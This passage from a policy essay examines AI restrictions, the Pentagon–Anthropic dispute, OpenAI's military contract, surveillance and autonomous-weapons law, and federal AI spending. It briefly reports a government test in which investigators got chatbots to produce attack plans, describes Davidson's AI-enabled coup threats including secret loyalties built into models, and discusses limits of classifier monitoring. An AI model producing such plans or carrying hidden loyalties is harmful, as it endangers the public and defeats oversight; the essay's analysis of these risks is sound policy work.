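According to this argument, restrictions transfer power to the state, but some restrictions are meant to prevent disasters that would leave almost everybody worse off. An attack with an engineered virus, for example, would kill soldiers and officials as well as ordinary citizens. If keeping a model private made such an attack less likely, the public might reasonably accept some loss of power in return.

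In a Government Accountability Office test described in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), investigators posed as would-be attackers and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. A plan is still a long way from an attack, but the test suggests that developers' own safeguards are not enough to prevent misuse.

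Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, worries about a larger danger, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of one being built within a year at one in three if nothing slows development. He wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A state that could not control such a system would gain nothing from being the only one allowed to have it.

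The danger that someone will steal a model or that its developer will lose control of it is a strong reason for some restrictions, but it doesn't justify exempting the state, since a military laboratory faces the same danger. The more a rule depends on a danger to everyone, the harder it is to justify exempting the army. This argument also doesn't support restrictions on ordinary uses of AI that threaten nobody.

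### Coups and private armies

Leaving AI unrestricted could also allow private groups to challenge the state, or to replace it. Tom Davidson and colleagues studied how AI might make this possible in 2025. As Davidson explained in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), people who want to seize power have always needed others to fight for them and keep the economy running. AI could do that work instead. He distinguishes three threats:

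- In a military coup, plotters use AI to subvert the existing armed forces.
- In what Davidson calls self-built hard power, a private group creates its own armed forces, controlled by AI.
- In autocratisation, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on their own power.

Somebody could also build a secret loyalty into an AI system during its development, so that it appeared to serve its owner while really serving someone else. That would make any of these plots harder to detect.

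Davidson's research supports some restrictions on private developers, but it also supports the critics' concern about exemptions. The risk of private armies is a clear reason to restrict companies. Military coups and autocratisation are dangers from inside the state, and a rule that restrained companies but exempted the army could make them worse. Models could also have secret loyalties, which is a reason for outsiders to inspect the models that armies use as well as those that companies sell.

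Patel would not accept a private company with an insurmountable lead in AI, but in March he expected many competing developers. His more recent views make that expectation harder to rely on. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

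If AI does the work of AI research, the companies with the most computing power may pull ahead. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing capacity coming online this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Kimi K3 is evidence against this, since its developer got close to the frontier from outside this small group. Nobody yet knows whether companies behind the frontier can still do that once AI runs most of the research.

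A private army would also need drones, robots or other weapons, which are easier for a state to find than software. Laws against private armed forces could therefore deal with part of this threat without restricting who may use a model. These laws would do little against a group that took over the state's own weapons.

### Rules for the state itself

A legislature can restrict an army and a court can overrule a minister, so the argument is also mistaken in treating the state as a single actor that makes rules only for other people. Judge Lin blocked most of the government's measures against Anthropic, although the government controlled the military and she did not.

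Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, includes several limits of this kind. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, lists limits on domestic autonomous weapons, stronger privacy protections, safeguards on government use of AI, and a right for citizens to use AI when dealing with the state. The last proposal would give people more access to AI and so narrow the gap that worries the critics.

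The essay also proposes restricting data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Government agencies buy from these brokers, so the restrictions could weaken the state. This is a counterexample to the claim that restricting private companies always shifts power to the government.

A limit on the state works only if someone can enforce it, and with the phone records, the court that might have enforced one gave its approval in secret. Patel still ends his essay by calling for laws and norms against government use of AI for mass surveillance and censorship. He argues that nothing else will work, because even if the leading developers all refuse to help, some other company will eventually agree.

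### Careful developers and their rivals

Competition also makes it harder for developers to be careful, a point Patel accepts although he opposes most regulation. A developer that spends more of its computing power on safety research, blocks dangerous uses or slows the use of AI to build its successors will fall behind rivals that don't. These precautions also achieve little unless the whole industry takes them. A common rule would let developers be careful without falling behind their competitors.

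In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and calls the current race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he does not trust Amodei to set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He sees the alternative to state rules as rules made by a few executives whom the public cannot vote out.

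Developers' red lines have the same problem, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused to drop its limits. If the law barred the government from using AI for mass surveillance, a developer would not lose a contract by refusing to help with it.

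## Limits set by contract and limits set by statute

In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that legislators should write the limits, because nobody should expect the military or a company to look after the public. They expect an army to try to fight as well as the law lets it, and a company to try to win customers. In their view, Congress should restrict the military if Americans find mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, and strengthen the protections in purchasing law if Americans dislike seeing the government bully a supplier.

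Sanders and Schneier wrote this in the week after the ban, and they called Amodei's stand "primarily posturing". They say the leading models perform about equally well, so a reputation for morality helps to sell one and may be worth more than the lost contracts. This is a guess about motives, and Anthropic told a court that the ban could cost it billions. But their argument holds even if Amodei was sincere, because the Pentagon can still replace his company. They add that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which Anthropic's contract did not cover.

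A statute could cover every model the military uses, whoever made it. Congress has not passed such a statute, so for now the limits are mostly in contracts. OpenAI says its contract protects the public better than Anthropic's did.

### OpenAI's agreement and Anthropic's terms

OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February, published extracts the next day and added two clauses on surveillance on 2 March. Much less of Anthropic's side is public. The fullest account is *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who relied partly on private sources and warned that they could be wrong.

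| Subject | OpenAI's agreement | What Anthropic had or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purposes | The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | Lawful purposes, with two exceptions |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought personal data | No mass domestic surveillance, and no bulk analysis of third-party and public data on Americans |
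| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law or policy "requires human control" | No autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain |
| Technical safeguards | OpenAI runs its own and keeps "full discretion" over them | Claude Gov had trained refusals and classifiers, and their future was under negotiation |
| Engineers on site | Security-cleared OpenAI staff help military users | Anthropic had such engineers, though perhaps not as a contractual right |
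| Termination | OpenAI says it may end the contract if the government breaks it | Wording not public; Anthropic offered to help with a changeover |

The clauses that OpenAI published in February mostly commit the military to obeying existing law and policy. Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses that the law allows. According to Mowshowitz, people on both sides believed that under an "all lawful use" clause, a company could not legally train its model to refuse a lawful request. If they are right, a developer can train its model to refuse a lawful use only if the contract prohibits that use. OpenAI evidently disagrees, since it accepted the clause and says it still controls its safeguards.

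Anthropic and the Pentagon also argued about the words "as appropriate". A clause described by Emil Michael said the Pentagon would "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", but only as appropriate. Anthropic's lawyers saw this as a loophole. Mowshowitz can imagine a good reason for the wording, because an enemy might try to use an override switch. But if the Pentagon decided that no switch was appropriate, the clause would have no effect. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) similarly cites a person familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic feared that the department would set the restrictions aside whenever it thought this necessary.

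According to Mowshowitz, by the end the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If he is right, the dispute was about this particular use as well as who had the right to set limits, although the Pentagon would not have called the use mass surveillance.

OpenAI says that later government changes to the rules would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text gives this only limited support. The only rule it cites by exact date is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and that date appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions only law, regulation and "Department policy". The years attached to the surveillance statutes are the years Congress passed them, and Congress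 has amended them many times since. Mowshowitz reports that almost all the legal opinions he saw disagreed with OpenAI.

The published extracts also leave out what might be the most important part, the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government blacked out that entire section. It might explain who can inspect OpenAI's classifiers and whether the Pentagon can overrule them. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over the equivalent documents for their classified work, which may contain one. Two other documents contain a request that OpenAI keep refusals to a minimum, though OpenAI and the Pentagon say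 these were drafts released by mistake.

A presidential order has since made OpenAI's control over its safeguards less certain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, tells security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. A classifier that can block requests, and that OpenAI can update at will, seems to let the company do that. The memorandum also refers to changes made without the government's "knowledge and approval", so safeguards that the Pentagon has accepted may be allowed. But if OpenAI needs approval, it probably cannot keep full discretion.

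OpenAI's final remedy is to end the contract, which has become a weaker threat as the Pentagon has signed up more suppliers. Ending it would also be risky, because the memorandum orders agencies to drop firms that repeatedly act against its policies, even if they are only subcontractors, and allows exceptions of no more than a year. After what happened to Anthropic, a company would need to be very sure that the government had broken the contract before ending it.

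### What the law says about surveillance

A promise to obey the law protects Americans only from surveillance that the law forbids. As Amodei and Patel both complained, agencies can buy records they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom Mowshowitz quotes, says intelligence agencies can analyse Americans through commercial databases "without recourse", and he expects language models to "turbocharge" this.

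OpenAI's March amendment addresses the problem directly. It says that the Pentagon understands the contract to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that it has bought. Carson thinks this goes beyond current law and is an improvement, provided that officials apply it in good faith. He then imagines himself as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer trying to get around it:

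- "Surveillance" is a technical term in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying inside the United States, and it roughly means intercepting communications. Searching a purchased database is therefore not surveillance.
- "Tracking" implies following somebody over time. A single search for everyone who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would not count.
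- "Monitoring" also implies persistence, so a one-off search is not monitoring either.
- The clause records what "the Department understands", which a lawyer could argue is weaker than a plain prohibition.

The argument about "surveillance" is strained, because the clause explicitly mentions purchased data and a judge would hesitate to read the clause as meaningless. The argument about one-off searches is stronger. In any case, the Pentagon's own lawyers would interpret the clause first, probably in secret, and the question might never reach a judge.

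Government lawyers interpreted the word "relevant" in the Patriot Act broadly. The secret court that approved the bulk collection of phone records accepted that practically everybody's records were relevant because some of them might turn out to be. Nobody could have learned this by reading the Act. The interpretation became public in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about the program.

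Snowden's documents also showed how the NSA used Section 702 of FISA, which Congress wrote to let agencies obtain foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. When a foreigner writes to an American, the NSA gets the American's messages too, and calls this incidental collection. OpenAI's amendment says its system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance". A lawyer could argue that analysing messages collected incidentally is not intentional surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's terms might have had the same gap, because Mowshowitz reports that late in the talks the company became willing to let the Pentagon use Claude under FISA.

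OpenAI has one further protection. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. That excludes the most obvious users for now, but a new agreement could have different terms.

Some of the legal authorities listed in OpenAI's contract are easier to change than others. The contract cites the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, a presidential order on intelligence work and the Pentagon's own directives. Changing a statute takes an act of Congress, but a president can rewrite the order and the Pentagon can rewrite its directives. The contract bars the use of OpenAI's system for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it. That Act restricts the use of the military as police, but Congress has written exceptions to it.

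### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to "a number of news reports", neither US law nor Pentagon policy bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has selected.

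The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that judgment need not mean manual control. A commander who decides when, where and why to launch a weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then finds its own target.

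OpenAI says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract clause it published applies only where law or policy "requires human control". If the directive requires judgement rather than control, the clause may forbid very little.

OpenAI also relies on supplying its models only through the cloud, and says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That is probably true of a drone that has lost contact with its base. But a drone with a working link could take instructions from a model in a data centre, and Bloomberg noted that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems. Anthropic reportedly thought the distinction between cloud and onboard models made no difference, because a model like Claude would run in the cloud anyway. One team's entry in a Pentagon drone-swarm competition already used OpenAI's models to turn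 spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy.

The directive restrains the military mainly through procedures. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The weapons must also pass realistic tests. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or receive an operator's instructions before continuing. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

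The U.S. Department of Defense does not require that review for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. The exemption presumably covers the Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun from the 1980s that Sanders and Schneier mention to show that autonomous weapons are not new. The directive does not apply to cyber operations or to systems that are not weapons.

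That last exclusion may matter most for frontier models. A program that reads intelligence reports and suggests what to bomb is not obviously a weapon, so it might never go through the directive's reviews. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also calls for the Pentagon to update its definitions, but in a more limited way.

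Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which put the deadline in early September. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June, worried that a rushed rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026). Even if the Pentagon replaces the 2023 text, OpenAI can argue that its testing clause still refers to the old one. That argument would be much harder to make about the clause on human control.

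The Pentagon's rule on human judgement seems to have still been in force at the end of March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service listed it as policy. Some critics had thought that the Pentagon had already dropped it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said on 3 March that Hegseth's January strategy had "apparently removed" the rule.

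The Pentagon has also described the directive inaccurately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one official as claiming that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive sets out how to approve weapons that need no operator after activation. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was more candid at the time, telling reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

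Congress has at least made it harder to relax these rules quietly. It has passed three reporting requirements since 2023:

- The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain its reasons.
- It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- It must notify Congress when it waives the directive's requirements, under U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision of the last annual defence act.

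### Finding out that someone has broken a limit

On the first day of the war with Iran, a US airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. Anthropic's terms prohibited attacks without a human decision, so using Claude to help choose a target would not necessarily have broken them. But if Anthropic does not know whether the military used Claude in a strike, it cannot know whether a person checked Claude's output.

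Mowshowitz reported in March that Anthropic's engineers could monitor what military users asked, but Judge Lin made an undisputed finding that the company could not see their prompts. The finding is better evidence, though an engineer helping a user in person would presumably have seen some of the work.

OpenAI says that running its own classifiers in the cloud will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. For that to work, a classifier has to flag a suspicious request, and someone with the right clearance has to read it and then find out what the user was doing. The last step is the hardest. One of Carson's examples is a request for the names of people in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone near a certain street on a certain day. An analyst could type the same words to find a foreign spy or to list the people at a protest. A user could also split a forbidden task into several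 innocent-looking requests.

OpenAI's engineers might notice what a classifier misses. The contract reported by The Intercept allows them to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations in each region. But their job is to make the system useful to the officers around them, so it would be awkward for them to police those officers. Secrecy rules could also prevent them from telling OpenAI's executives what they had seen. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set.

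Journalists sometimes learn how a model is being used before its supplier does. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran, despite Hegseth's ban. Suppliers can't rely on leaks like this to enforce a contract because they are too unpredictable.

A statute gives more people a reason to inspect a classified network, though the network remains just as secret. Inspectors general and the relevant committees of Congress have cleared staff and can demand records, which a supplier generally cannot do. A statute may also give rights to the people it is meant to protect. An American whom the military had spied on could not normally sue for breach of OpenAI's contract, because that person did not sign it.

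FISA lets people sue over illegal surveillance, but they have to prove that it happened to them, so the right is of limited use to people who cannot find out whether they were surveilled. In 2013, a few months before Snowden's disclosures, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages.

### Bills that would make the red lines law

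Democrats began turning the red lines into legislation less than two weeks after the ban. On 11 March, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff was writing a bill on both subjects. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced her AI Guardrails Act six days later. According to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), the bill would prohibit three Pentagon uses of AI, including domestic mass surveillance and launching nuclear weapons.

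The third ban is on autonomous killing, and it may be weaker than the bill's publicity suggests. A press release from the Office of Senator Slotkin (2026) says the bill would stop autonomous weapons from killing "without human authorization". But Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, quotes the bill as requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", the flexible phrase from the directive. An officer might meet that requirement without authorising each attack.

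Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, from 2 June, covers the same three subjects and would also ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. Senior officials would have to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. According to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), no other senator had joined the bill when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk describes another proposal that would protect staff who report misuse of AI. Its limits would also apply when the Pentagon helps other federal agencies, so those agencies could not ask the military to do what the bill forbids.

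The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, is the most likely route for any of this because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the AI provisions to a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft would:

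- require autonomous weapons to let a human supervise them, intervene and take manual control;
- make the weapons keep records of which targets they selected and why;
- turn the directive's review process into law and specify how the Pentagon must test the weapons;
- create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

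Records of how a weapon chose its targets would help investigators with the problem that Amodei's answer exposed. But the draft would not put Anthropic's red line on weapons into law. It largely supports lethal autonomous weapons and directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS points out that it does not describe that judgment in detail. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

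The draft is weaker on surveillance. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. Liang finds its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. Anthropic and the Pentagon reportedly stayed furthest apart on surveillance, which is also where existing law leaves the largest gap.

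In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, Slotkin called the inclusion of AI limits in the committee's starting text "a real sign that people know we need some left and right limits". Liang is more cautious about final passage because the House version leaves much more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues.

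*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had only been approved in committee. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to put robust limits in the final bill. The two chambers must agree on a single text before it can go to the president, so the stronger Senate provisions could easily be dropped.

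### Whether statutes are too slow or too easy to reinterpret

OpenAI changed its contract within three days of signing it, whereas by October Congress had been considering the same subject for seven months without passing a law. Even supporters of the defence bill doubt that lawmakers can keep up with the technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on it would be out of date six months later.

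Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. It needs authority from Congress, and the Senate committee's draft would create a similar command. But according to an internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. The command is supposed to begin operating by October 2027. Congress may end up writing rules for an organisation that already exists and has started buying weapons.

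Rounds's objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Technical standards for testing a model could well be outdated in six months, so it makes sense to leave them in a directive that officials review every year. But a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or on buying Americans' location records in bulk does not depend on which model is newest. Horowitz is not very worried about the new directive, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress could usefully pass a law that keeps humans central to decisions about force.

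Secret interpretation is a more serious objection because it affects both statutes and contracts. Trump's June memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so what it prohibits depends on what government lawyers consider lawful. It also orders a classified annex, so the public cannot read the whole policy. If Congress banned "mass surveillance" without defining it, officials could secretly interpret that phrase to suit themselves, as they did with "relevant".

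The phone records program also shows why a statute is still useful. In 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures, a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the program. Congress ended the bulk collection a month later and told the government to publish significant opinions of the secret court, at least in summary. This process began only after a leak, when the program had already run for years. But once people knew how the government interpreted the law, judges could reject that interpretation and legislators could change the text. If the only limit had been in a contract with a phone company, the company would have had to decide whether to enforce it against the government.

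New statutes would also strengthen the contracts that the Pentagon has already signed. If a contract permits "any lawful use", a use that Congress forbids immediately stops being permitted, whether the model is OpenAI's or another company's. The Pentagon could not avoid the limit by changing suppliers, and no company would have to ask for it and risk being treated as Anthropic was.

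## What the US government has bought and what it is worth to developers

Anthropic lost a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million because it insisted on limits that Congress had not written into law. The company's financial loss depends on how much of that amount it would have received. The public record has large gaps, but the sums it contains are far smaller than $200 million.

### Four agreements with a $200 million ceiling

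The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, and the CDAO said the companies would build "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025).

The Pentagon also publishes daily notices of its larger contracts, which include the amount it commits on signing. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, with an initial obligation of $1,999,998. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same two figures for Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase, whose award matches xAI's. So when the Pentagon announced the deals, it had committed just under $8 million of a possible $800 million, or 1 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M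 each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out that the rest depended on options the Pentagon might never exercise.

HigherGov, a company that republishes federal procurement data, has a later record of OpenAI's agreement, from 31 March 2026, nine months after it began. The obligation was still $2.0 million. The Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its maximum value by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

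HigherGov's 2025 records for the other three developers, Anthropic, Google and xAI, also list a maximum of $1,999,998. This seems to contradict the $200 million ceiling. The most likely explanation is that the database counts only the work the Pentagon has ordered, while the ceiling covers everything it might order. If so, each developer could count on about $2 million when it signed.

In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, hired OpenAI for a year of "AI platform training". The contract attracted almost no attention. HigherGov lists its value as $3.5 million, all of it obligated. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, calculated that this was about 75 per cent more than the Pentagon had obligated under its better-known agreement with OpenAI.

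Poulson also explains why such contracts are hard to find. USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website, leaves out other transaction agreements because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. A separate procurement database includes them, but since late February 2026 the government has redirected its visitors to a site that requires an account to view OpenAI's Cyber Command contract. The data can also be falsified. A security researcher inserted two fictitious $1 subcontracts to OpenAI into official databases, and told Poulson that the amounts could have been anything.

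All of these figures are obligations. What the developers have actually received could be lower still.

### What the released contract papers add

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained show that all four developers agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and military intelligence. They also agreed to provide some services that are closer to consulting than to selling software. Their engineers and policy experts would take part in simulated crises with Pentagon staff, hold seminars and forecast the risks of coming models.

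As the work went on, amendments to the agreements added items to the Pentagon's purchases, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over one such amendment, which would have put Claude on classified networks under new terms.

OpenAI signed its own amendment for classified networks on 27 February. A month later, HigherGov still recorded the same obligation. The Pentagon may have paid for the classified work through another agreement or a cloud provider, it may keep such spending out of public databases, or it may not yet have spent anything. The released papers do not show which explanation is right, so they are better evidence of how closely the companies worked with the military than of how much they earned.

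Even a $2 million prototype agreement in 2025 could be valuable to a developer, because it improved the developer's chance of a much larger payment later. According to The Intercept, the 2025 prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on classified networks. HigherGov lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements as competitively awarded, so the Pentagon could follow a successful prototype with a full-scale purchase without a new competition.

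### The classified-network agreements and GenAI.mil

Larger payments may begin with the agreements of 1 May 2026, but the Pentagon announced them without prices. It named eight companies, while *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported seven that day. SiliconANGLE's list omits Oracle.

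It was also unclear what some of the companies were selling. As SiliconANGLE noted, Nvidia is best known for its chips but also makes AI development tools and publishes its own language models. Reflection still had no public model, so its agreement probably gave the Pentagon early access to future ones. Because the prices are not public, any estimate of what the Pentagon pays developers has to start from the 2025 agreements and could be badly out of date.

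GenAI.mil has no published price, but 1.3 million people had used it by May, about 43 per cent of the staff whom Hegseth wants to give access to leading models. Google's Gemini was on the portal for more than eight months before ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August, which gave Google a head start in getting military staff used to its product.

The number of users does not show how often they use the tool or whether they had a choice. At a conference in September, an official told Vincent about an "edict" requiring subordinates to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted to force people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but such orders increase the number of users whether or not the tool helps them.

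### Civilian agencies at a dollar or less

Developers charged the civilian government almost nothing for their models. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025). OpenAI also charged $1 per agency, according to Briefly's *The rise of the $1 a year AI deal*. The following month xAI charged 42 cents per organisation for Grok, which GSA (2025) called the lowest price and longest term so far. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, count 441 federal agencies, so a developer that charged each of them a dollar would earn $441.

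Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* interprets the first year as a way for companies to establish themselves in government before charging for paid versions. It compares this to Palantir, which started with small pilot projects and later won large defence and intelligence contracts. It also quotes the technology policy scholar Darrell West, who thinks government agreements improve a company's chances of survival as the AI market narrows.

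OpenAI has now begun charging more. Under an agreement that GSA expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, agencies pay half the normal price for the tokens they use, for 27 months. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. GSA said that the earlier deals had let agencies try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase, and that charging by use was "the next logical step".

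The new agreement has no minimum order and no platform fee, so an agency can stop using ChatGPT without owing anything. OpenAI will have to keep its customers through habit and the trouble of moving work to another model.

GSA also estimates that its AI deals have saved the government about $1.4 billion and reached roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. If GSA measured the savings against normal prices, the discounts were worth more than the four Pentagon ceilings combined. Developers probably gave up much less than $1.4 billion in sales, because many agencies would not have bought as much at full price.

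### The revenue comparison

Fortune reported in November 2026, from a securities filing, that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had described its Pentagon agreement as lasting two years, so if the Pentagon had spent the entire $200 million evenly over that period, Anthropic would have received $25 million a quarter.

The official notice gave a completion date of July 2026, only one year after signing. The table therefore also shows the results if the Pentagon had spent everything in one year and if it spent only the $2 million on record.

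| Assumption | Per quarter | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ceiling over two years | $25 million | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| Full ceiling over one year | $50 million | 3.6% | 0.29% |
| Recorded obligation over two years | $0.25 million | 0.02% | 0.0015% |

The last column is hypothetical, since the Pentagon had cancelled the agreement by then, but it shows how little Anthropic would have gained by keeping the agreement. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $200 million about every 26 hours.

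The day after the ban, Fortune (2026) likewise wrote that losing the contract was not a huge blow to Anthropic, which was reportedly on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. Anthropic later earned nearly that much in one quarter.

The other developers did not depend on these agreements either. In July 2025 Breaking Defense compared the $800 million total with OpenAI's $10 billion in annualised revenue and the $40 billion it had raised in March. Spread over two years, the maximum value of OpenAI's agreement was equal to 1 per cent of that revenue a year. The share would be lower for Google, whose parent company is much larger, and probably highest for xAI, which had the least revenue of the four.

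Federal AI spending as a whole is also small beside the developers' commercial sales. Denford and colleagues examined 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, and the Pentagon accounted for 98.9 per cent of it. The government had obligated only $7.2 billion, or about 8 per cent of the potential value. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice the obligated amount.

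This method misses a cloud contract that supplies Claude without mentioning AI, and it includes contractors that have never trained a frontier model, so the $7.2 billion is only a rough guide to the size of the market. But the total has clearly grown. The government had obligated $675 million in the previous set of contracts, which covered about 20 months instead of 30.

### Sales that the ceilings leave out

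A developer can earn money from the military without a contract with it. When CDAO announced the July 2025 awards, it listed several other systems through which staff could already use commercial models, including an Army workspace run by the company Ask Sage, the data platform Advana and Palantir's Maven. A unit that uses a model inside Maven is Palantir's customer, and the developer's share depends on private agreements between companies.

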